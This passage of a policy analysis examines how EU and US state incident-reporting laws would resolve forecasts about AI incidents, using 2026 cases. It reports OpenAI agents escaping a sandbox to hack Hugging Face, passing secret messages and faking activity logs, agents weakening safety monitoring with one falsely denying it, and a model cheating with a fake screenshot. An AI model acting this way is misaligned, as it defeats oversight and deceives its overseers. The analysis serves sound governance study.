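The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The duties of general-purpose model providers, including reporting, stayed on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes.

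Article 73, which covers incident reporting, has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in another chapter. Pinsent Masons (2026) listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties that would move to late 2027, but it was writing before legislators adopted the Omnibus.

In practice the reporting duty applies to almost nothing, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Chapter III, Section 1). Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly after them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that this exemption also covers further units of the same model, as long as the design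 stays the same.

The provider of a recruitment tool that goes on sale in December 2026 seems to have no duty to report incidents at first, and will acquire one after 2 December 2027 only if it redesigns the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not redesigned. A resolver should therefore treat the absence of Article 73 reports before December 2027 as uninformative. After that date, missing reports will still be weak evidence about older systems.

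The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. The AI Office is now solely responsible for a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It is also responsible for AI systems that are, or are built into, the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these two categories will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

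For example, if OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, whereas a start-up that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. A forecast about recruitment tools in general would need the reports sent to both.

National authorities still oversee several kinds of AI system, including certain systems for police, border agencies, banks and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas says the infrastructure exception covers biometric systems, but the exception refers to point 2 of the Act's Annex III, and the Omnibus places biometrics at point 1. This error matters for forecasts about power grids or water plants, because reports of AI incidents there will usually not go to the AI Office.

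Some reports will go to other regulators. For sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under the EU's cybersecurity law, the draft guidance would limit Article 73 reporting to the fundamental-rights category. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of most of the Act, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. A resolver for a forecast about deaths caused by factory robots would have to look for reports under those rules.

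### Models that nobody has released

Many precursor events involve models still in testing, and the AI Act may not cover them. According to Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The state laws cover a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, so they avoid this problem.

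In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and discussed whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

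The best argument that the reporting duties cover models kept for internal use comes from the code, whose signatories recognise that they should manage risks along a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. Act legal reads the reporting commitments the same way. But a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the Act, and this one is worded for models that eventually reach the market, which models kept for internal use never do.

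Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, and OpenAI did report it. They also warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Arnold and Llerena describe the agents in the break-in as running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. It would be harder to tell whether an escape involving only an unreleased model was reportable, so the lack of a report would give a resolver only weak evidence that no such escape had happened.

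Location may matter as well. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and where the EU was affected. The resolver of a forecast about events worldwide can't assume that the AI Office would hear of an incident that affected only Brazil, for example.

### The same four forecasts under EU law

The table applies EU law to the four events from the comparison of state laws. Again, nobody is hurt in any of them. The model has systemic risk, and its developer has released it in the EU.

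| Forecast event | State laws | EU, developer signed the safety chapter | EU, developer did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Not triggered | Probably triggered | Probably not triggered |
| A model escapes its sandbox | Arguable | Triggered only if the escape becomes a serious cybersecurity breach or causes a listed harm | Triggered only if the escape causes a listed harm |
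| A model carries out a cyberattack that costs $200 million | Not triggered | Triggered, if the developer suspects its model | Probably triggered |
| A model hides its actions from the developer's monitor | Arguable | Not triggered | Not triggered |

The gap between signatories and other companies is largest for weight theft. Without the code, the resolver would have to treat the theft as serious harm to property, which is hard to argue because the thief makes a copy and the developer keeps the original. The definition also requires an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, which usually means a model together with the software around it, so a file of weights on a server doesn't obviously qualify.

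Under EU law, whether a sandbox escape must be reported depends mainly on what the model does after it gets out. If it reaches the internet, looks around and stops, the escape is probably a near miss. If it breaks into another company's servers or copies its own weights, a signatory probably has to report it. It makes no difference whether the model deceived anyone, although that is the first obstacle to reporting under the state laws. A forecast would match the EU duty better if it predicted whether a model will both escape and gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers.

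The cyberattack is the clearest case in which EU law covers an event that the state laws miss. A loss of $200 million is serious by any ordinary standard, and it doesn't matter whether a human directed the attack. It is less clear whether the loss counts as harm to property, since much of it might come from cancelled orders rather than damaged systems, but a signatory would also have to report the attack as a cybersecurity breach. The greater risk is that the developer never connects the attack with its model. Commitment 9 reduces that risk somewhat because, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents and give users and outsiders a way to report them.

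The state laws are the better source for settling forecasts about a model that hides its actions. The code lists the ability to evade human oversight among the sources of systemic risk that developers must consider, and its definition of loss of control covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But both provisions are part of the code's rules on assessing risk, and neither makes the behaviour reportable when it harms nobody, so a model could deceive its monitor every week without the developer having a serious incident to report in the EU.

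## Testing the definitions on the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents from several leading developers broke into other organisations' computers, so a resolver can now test the legal definitions on real events. The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented, because the company and OpenAI both published accounts and outside researchers investigated.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to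 machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly by using stolen credentials. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation, which the San Francisco news site Mission Local summarises. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and about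 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May.

### Whether California required a report

The attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so only the deception category of the state laws could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's elements in July, before METR published.

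They see some case for deception, because the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Arnold and Llerena think the exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. The benchmark, ExploitGym, tests offensive hacking on set tasks, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it with an attack on a real company in mind. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since the exception covers only evaluations meant to bring out deception of the developer.

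They had the most trouble with the risk element. Better hacking ability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so does almost any improvement in a model. Little money was lost and nobody was hurt, so they thought the event was far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute. They concluded that the state laws arguably didn't require a report.

METR's findings make the case for a report stronger than it was in July. Faking an activity log almost certainly counts as a deceptive technique, and it would mislead OpenAI. An attack that hundreds of cooperating agents carried out without orders also comes closer to the autonomous cyberattack in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the laws give no baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so OpenAI could accept all of METR's findings and still decide it had nothing to report.

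California officials have agreed with that conclusion. On 10 August, at a legislative hearing on the attack, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This reason is of limited use to a resolver because it doesn't identify which element was missing. Cal OES may think that the agents weren't deceptive, that the risk hadn't materially increased, or that the evaluation exception applied, and each view would lead to a different answer for the next escape. Snow spoke before METR reported the faked logs, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't mention them.

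Snow's remark is the closest thing to an official ruling, but it doesn't bind a court. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the attack, and the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. A judge interpreting the reporting duty could disagree with Cal OES, possibly years after a resolver had resolved the question.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the law passed, it was no secret that none of the companies had met the threshold for a report. So the legislature set the threshold above any incident it knew of. A resolver should expect few or no reports even from companies that comply fully, which means outsiders can't tell from a lack of reports whether companies are complying.

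### The report that OpenAI filed in the EU

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, according to Euractiv. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from the company.

That confirmation is ambiguous because it appeared in a story about a different event, in which OpenAI agents took over a German website in May. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a training firm's commentary, assumed that the report concerned the website. Ten days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had filed nothing about the website, so Regnier was probably referring to the Hugging Face report. A resolver who relied on his words alone could easily have recorded a report for the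 wrong incident.

#### Whether the AI Act required it

OpenAI's filing doesn't prove that it had a duty to file. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in likely falls outside the reporting duty for that reason. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as the regulatory news service MLex (2026) explains, and it is unclear whether a model's escape counts as such testing. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

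OpenAI would have had trouble relying on the exemption in this case. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already a released product in Europe.

The harm requirement is another obstacle. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) doubt that the Act's definition covers the break-in, since it caused none of the four listed harms. They add that Commission guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. The Code of Practice solves most of this problem for OpenAI, which signed it in 2025, because the code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a trigger for reporting.

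Future incidents could fall outside the duty, as Bastians and Herbosch warn. In this case, a released model took part and its developer had signed the code. If an unreleased model escaped from a developer that hadn't signed, and broke into another company without causing serious damage, the developer could argue that the Act didn't apply to the model and that no listed harm had occurred. Those arguments are likely to come up often, since developers usually test their most capable models before releasing them.

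#### What the Commission has done since

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. In October the Commission asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Press accounts nevertheless describe this as an investigation. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

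Those proceedings may not help a resolver much. The people who described the plans to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could fine a company for that without deciding whether the break-in was a serious incident.

#### What OpenAI did not report

RubyGems is an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attack. The Commission's spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

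If so, the EU's reports currently cover only the worst events, and the lack of a report is weak evidence about whether a lesser attack took place. The one report that journalists have clearly confirmed also concerns an attack that both companies had already made public, so forecasters learned nothing new from it about whether the attack happened.

### Deception without an attack, and an attack without deception

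At Hugging Face, the agents attacked an outsider and seem to have deceived their developer. Two other cases each involved only one of these, so they test the deception category better.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

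These cases match the statute's wording on "controls or monitoring" better than any other known incident of 2026. The target was the developer, the agents did weaken its monitoring, and the phrase "routine instructions" suggests ordinary work, not a staged evaluation. Deception is hard to show in the case where the agent denied nothing, because an agent that misreads its instructions and acts openly hasn't deceived anyone. The false denial is a better candidate, but it came after the monitoring was already weaker, and the statute covers deception used *to subvert* controls. The state could argue that a lie that keeps the monitoring weak is part of subverting it. OpenAI could reply that models often give wrong accounts of their own actions without aiming to mislead.

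The risk element then depends almost entirely on OpenAI's interpretation. If the company believes the behaviour was benign over-persistence, it has reason to conclude that catastrophic risk hasn't materially increased. If it has no explanation, it doesn't know whether the risk has increased, and California requires a report only when a developer *discovers* a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will require one when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the same event in 2027 would be more likely to produce a report there. EU law almost certainly doesn't require a report, since nobody suffered harm.

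The June breach of an Australian Medicare portal fails the state definition more clearly than the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI agent broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The victim was a foreign government rather than the developer, so the deception category could apply only if the agent also hid its actions from OpenAI, and public accounts don't suggest that it did. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the breach, including its delay in telling the government, but that delay doesn't count because the statute concerns deception by the model. The breach also caused no known injury.

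It is less certain whether the Medicare incident is reportable under EU rules. OpenAI signed the code, so it arguably has to report a serious cybersecurity breach wherever it happens. But the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about effects in the EU, which suggests that it considers location relevant.

Tests run by outsiders create another gap. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If a model in such a test deceived the laboratory's monitors, it would probably not have deceived "its frontier developer", so the state laws might not apply, however elaborate the deception.

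The scope of the evaluation exception is also unclear. In April, according to KQED, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated environment and make contact from outside. The model did so, then went further and built a route to the wider internet. The exception plainly covers the escape, which the evaluation was designed to elicit, but the statute does not make clear whether it also covers the steps nobody asked for.

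Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the other incidents disclosed over the summer either, including the German website incident and unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the state definition.

### A stress test of ten incidents

The 2026 break-ins are mostly of one kind. Gomez and colleagues tried a wider range of incidents, including deepfakes and a terror plot, and looked for the reasons why escalation rules miss things. They wrote their own procedure with eight criteria, which a user applies in order:

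1. Did AI cause the incident, and with what confidence?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to escalation even if nobody has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that a user should assess them together?
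5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident falls into one of three classes. "Escalate" means it needs international coordination, "alert" means it calls for support or information sharing, and "discard" means it needs no international response.

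| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help; mass non-consensual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; poisoning of a model's training data by several agents |
| Alert (2) | Exposed database on a platform for AI agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard (3) | Alleged ricin plot; military targeting; failure to pass on a credible warning |

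The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events where the AI's part was easy to identify, such as the espionage case. It worked less well on slow harms such as the deepfakes and the psychological harm. These reached only level 3 in several categories of the published severity scale, which has no method for combining categories. The team escalated them because it grouped many small harms and judged the total to be severe, so another team might have classified them differently.

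A resolver can learn little from these results about how many incidents SB 53 or the AI Act would miss. The researchers tested their own procedure on incidents they had chosen and classified themselves, and then drew lessons for the laws. "Discard" also doesn't mean "not reportable", because the procedure was for deciding whether other countries should get involved. Their account of four design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents is more useful.

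Some triggers, such as the one for weight theft, require a report only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see a model give weapons advice without ever learning what followed. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. The confirmed-harm requirement most often affects forecasts about precursors.

At its peak, xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Assessed alone, a single image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while the millions of images together reach 4 or 5.

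The EU's fundamental-rights category is impractical to apply, because a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's figures are precise but leave out moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms use several smaller thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

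**Treating continuing harm as a single event.** OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no start or end date, so a rule built around incidents either never applies or always does. Gomez and colleagues propose the method banks use for fraud, which is to track losses against a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance.

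That last proposal would suit forecasters well, because a published rate can settle a question such as "will the share exceed 0.1% by June?" without a definition of an incident. But it needs common categories first, because Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations while OpenAI measures risk factors among users, so neither company's figure can settle a question about the other.

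### One forecast under each regime

Suppose a forecasting site had asked in December 2025, "Will an AI model escape its test environment and attack a third party in 2026?" The Hugging Face break-in fits that wording as closely as a real event is likely to, but the answer still depends on what evidence the resolution rules allow.

| What the resolution rules require | Resolution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
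| Public evidence | Yes | Hugging Face and OpenAI both confirmed the attack |
| An incident reportable in California | No | Cal OES said that it fell below the threshold |
| A report under the New York or Illinois law | No | Neither duty applies until 1 January 2027 |
| A report to the EU's AI Office | Yes | OpenAI filed one, and the press found out |
| An incident reportable under the AI Act | Unsettled | Lawyers disagree about the testing exemption and the harm requirement |

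Suppose a developer had put the chance at 10% and a critic had put it at 70%. If the question resolves on public evidence, the critic does far better, with a Brier score of 0.09 against the developer's 0.81. If it resolves on California's definition, the developer scores 0.01 and the critic 0.49. The ranking reverses for the same event and the same forecasts, and California's definition favors the developer, whose forecast was further from what happened.

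Questions about New York and Illinois would also resolve to a false "no", simply because neither state required reports in 2026. A careful question writer would void the question for those states. Both will require reports in 2027, but they use the same definition as California, so a false "no" would still be possible.

"Yes" is the correct answer to the EU question, but a resolver could reach it only because journalists reported the filing. If the rules had required that the event meet the Act's definition, and not just that a company make a filing, the question would still be open in December.

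Public evidence worked best here, though the table makes the case look simpler than it was. By 16 July it was public that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not that the agent had escaped from a test, so a resolver would have had to wait for OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists the event as an AI incident. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated and carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official view, so the entry is more useful for finding evidence than for settling a forecast.

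Hugging Face was also an unusually easy case because attacker and victim agreed on the main facts. If RubyGems had been the only candidate in 2026, the resolver would have had to weigh the researchers' account against the company's denial, with no official report to compare them with. A mandatory report would be most useful in a disputed case like that, but OpenAI didn't file one for RubyGems.

### Proposals to widen the triggers

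Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the most worrying events, such as model theft and loss of control, even when nobody is hurt. They think loss of control and deception should be enough to trigger a report, but not required. They would also base the duty to report on how much the government or the public would learn from a report. That would cover events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

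Some of these proposals are more useful for forecasting than others. A duty to report every theft of model weights matches a question that people already ask, and a resolver can apply it without estimating catastrophic risk. The criterion "unexpected" is much harder to apply. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to adjust the scope as they learn, since some events will matter less once people understand them. That is sensible for a regulator, but an escape that was reportable in 2027 might not be in 2029, so a fall in reports could reflect a rule change rather than safer models.

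Support for a lower threshold goes beyond policy researchers. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but since the break-in they have called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The governor's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated, but the law's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so widening the triggers would probably take a new law. In the EU, Lagodinsky told MLex that the Act would need updating if its testing exemption turned out to cover models that escape.

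The case against broad mandatory triggers comes mainly from the Frontier Model Forum, which warns that they would overwhelm regulators and make companies less willing to share early signs of trouble. Some evidence supports the first concern. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and in one case a model that was supposed to update a web app submitted a screenshot of a fake version. If every deception of a developer were reportable, however minor, an agency could receive a great many reports like that, and the count would mostly measure how hard each company looked.

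The 2026 record supports the other half of the warning less well. Voluntary disclosure worked for Hugging Face, and Anthropic published a full report on its own breakouts. But the public learned of the RubyGems incident from independent researchers and of the German website from Reuters, and Google spoke about Gemini only after a newspaper asked. Voluntary disclosure, which the Forum prefers, has therefore missed several of the events that a resolver would need to count, or revealed them late.

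Arnold and Llerena try to answer the objection by keeping reports easy to file. State reports already require only a few items, so a wider trigger would add little work, and legislators could reserve the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Events like the Hugging Face break-in could go into periodic reports instead of urgent ones, and companies could combine and anonymise them. Anonymous totals would settle a question about the whole industry, such as how many escapes happened in a year, but not one about a single company, and a developer's forecasts are usually about its own models.

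A trigger that covered only a model's unauthorised access to an outsider's computers might avoid most of these problems. It would have included Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the Gemini case, and left out the fake screenshot. Nobody would have to decide whether a model meant to deceive or whether catastrophic risk had gone up. The trigger would miss the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, because they attacked no outsider, so forecasts about concealment would still depend on the deception category.

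## Finding out what regulators will publish

A developer can file the report that a forecast calls for without the resolver ever hearing of it. The public learned of OpenAI's report to the EU about the Hugging Face break-in through the press, and no law required anyone to announce it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, found that the public had learned of recent incidents only through channels other than the official reporting systems.

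### What the three states will publish

The table compares what happens to incident reports under California's section 22757.13 (reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annual report | Due 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
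| Who gets it | Legislature and governor | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees | General Assembly and governor |
| Required contents | "Anonymized and aggregated" information on incidents the agency has reviewed | The same, plus recommended changes to the law and anything the office finds relevant to frontier model safety | Same as New York |
| Public-records requests for individual reports | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
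| Who else may see individual reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | General Assembly, governor, federal government, state agencies |

All three annual reports must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters, a California news site, concluded that the public won't learn which models were involved. It also wrote that the state will share the contents of incident reports with legislators and the governor. The law permits this but doesn't require it. The only document Cal OES must send them is the annual report.

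The laws require the agencies to send their annual reports to elected officials but have no provision about posting them online. California's will probably be public anyway, because the state's list of required reports has a column for a link to each one. The list showed nothing filed as of August 2026, and by early December neither the report nor an interim count seems to have come out. The report may also be late. According to LAist, a state legislator complained that the official report on California's 2018 Camp Fire didn't appear until ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025.

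The closest thing to an official number is in the Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Cal OES placed the best-known escape below the reporting threshold, so its first annual report could cover far fewer incidents, or none. That wouldn't contradict the governor's figure, which counts escapes rather than reports filed with Cal OES.

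### What a total can settle

California's law requires aggregated information about incidents but doesn't specify any particular figure. Cal OES could publish a total, a breakdown by legal category or a few paragraphs of description. A forecast that depends on a number therefore needs a rule for what happens if the report doesn't include that number.

Suppose the first report gives a total of three. That settles an industry-wide question, such as whether the report will cover at least one critical safety incident, but not whether OpenAI filed one. If the law covered ten developers, and each incident was equally likely to come from any of them, the chance that a given developer had at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The resolver would have only that probability, not an outcome to score. A total of zero would settle the question as "no" for every developer, at least for incidents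 that Cal OES had reviewed by then.

Totals can also test a group of forecasts. If ten developers each forecast a 2% chance of having a reportable incident during the year, and those forecasts are right and the incidents are independent, the chance that three or more developers have one is about 0.09%. A report that three different developers had incidents would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low as a group, although nobody outside the agency could tell whose were wrong. This test requires the report to give the number of developers as well as the number of incidents, since one company could be responsible for all three.

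A few features of the totals could mislead a resolver:

- They cover incidents that the agency has *reviewed* since its last report. An incident from December 2026 that Cal OES reviews in January will probably appear a year later, so the total for a report isn't the total for a calendar year.
- They may include reports from the public, and so events that no developer has confirmed. The resolver can't tell unless the agency separates these from developers' reports.
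- Illinois's first annual report isn't due until two years after its reporting duty begins. That report will probably combine incidents from 2027 and 2028, so it may not settle a question about either year.

### Why anonymity is hard to keep

Few companies train models above the states' threshold, since even the EU's lower threshold was expected to cover only 5 to 15. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements its law requires. Readers of an anonymised Illinois report can use that list to narrow down which developer it concerns.

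A little more detail could narrow the list further. If a report described a single incident in which a model used internally deceived its developer, readers would look for a company that had recently described such an event. If a report gave a total of two incidents, a developer that had filed one would know that another had happened, probably at a rival. Comparing the states' reports could reveal still more, because only New York's law has a location limit.

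The obvious defence is to publish less. Statistical offices often withhold a figure based on only a few companies, or replace it with a range. If Cal OES reported "between one and four" incidents, a resolver could settle whether there was at least one but not whether there were three. The ban on publishing information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity gives the agency another reason to be vague, since a useful description of an escape might reveal the flaw that the model exploited.

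A resolver who uses press coverage to work out the developer's identity by elimination will tend to pick companies that disclose their incidents, since a secretive company leaves nothing in the press to match. The forecasts of the more open developers would then resolve "yes" more often, for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What the EU may disclose

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act puts a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, whereas the American exemptions mainly free an agency from having to hand over a report on request. Article 78 protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, investigations, legal proceedings, and public and national security.

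That duty covers most of an incident report's contents, but it may not cover the fact that a company filed one. The Commission seems to take this view, since its spokesperson confirmed OpenAI's filing. A resolver can therefore ask the Commission whether it has received a report about a named event. The question has to identify the event precisely, because the spokesperson's confirmation was ambiguous.

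The Act doesn't appear to require the AI Office or national authorities to publish incident statistics. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but those notifications stay inside government. The Commission must also publish periodic evaluations of the Act, which have to cover topics such as penalties and the resources of national authorities, but not the number of incidents. GovAI adds that the EU regime doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

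Anyone living in the EU can also ask the Commission for a document it holds, under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and it should release any part that these exceptions don't cover. While the Commission is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, it would probably refuse a request for the reports themselves. A request for an internal table of totals might be more likely to succeed, but the law covers only existing documents, and the Commission may not have made such a table.

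### The confidential risk summaries

Large developers also send the state agencies summaries of internal-use risk, which could include forecasts. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs developers to the same portal for these summaries as for incident reports, so one agency could hold both a developer's forecast and the evidence that settles it. For example, a developer might give a 10% chance that a model in internal use will break into an outside organisation's computers in the next three months. The agency would have a dated copy, so the developer couldn't quietly revise the forecast after the event.

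The laws don't require such a number, only a summary of "any assessment", so the contents depend on which assessments the developer chose to make. In California a developer can replace the three-month default with another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, whereas in New York the office has to agree. Forecasts filed this way should state their own start and end dates, because a late summary could otherwise cover a period whose outcome the developer already knows.

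The main drawback is that almost nobody can read the summaries. They are exempt from records requests, and California and Illinois must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". California's reporting section doesn't require Cal OES to review them, so a forecast could go unread. The California and Illinois laws let officials share incident reports with other parts of government but don't mention the summaries. New York's law expressly allows its office to share both.

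New York's records exemption also contains what looks like a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. California's equivalent duty is in the section that corresponds to New York's 1421, so New York's drafters may have copied the exemption without correcting the reference. If a journalist argued that the error leaves the reports open to records requests, the argument would probably fail, because the same law requires the office to let developers submit them confidentially and to restrict access, and the state's records law separately protects trade secrets.

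An agency could score these forecasts itself and publish only the scores, but a single Brier score can reveal the outcome. If people know that a developer forecast 5%, a score of 0.0025 means the event didn't happen and a score of 0.9025 means it did. An average over many questions reveals much less. In New York and Illinois, the annual report could include such an average as information relevant to frontier model safety. California's law requires only information about incidents, so Cal OES would have to decide to publish the average separately.

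A developer that wants outsiders to check its forecasts could more simply put them in the risk summaries it publishes when it releases a new frontier model. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. The forecasts would be public from the start, but they would usually concern the released model, while many of the 2026 incidents happened during internal testing.

A developer could also file the forecast confidentially and publish its cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. When the developer releases the forecast, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The developer must add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise people could try every probability from 0% to 100% until the code matched.

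### Ways to settle a question without the full report

#### An official as resolver

An official who can already read the reports could apply the resolution rules and announce only the answer. The three reporting laws neither provide for this nor forbid it. A records exemption normally lets an agency refuse to release a document, but doesn't by itself stop officials from describing it. Agencies receive no money or instructions for settling forecasts, though, and one that is short of staff is unlikely to volunteer. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher whose report for the governor influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it.

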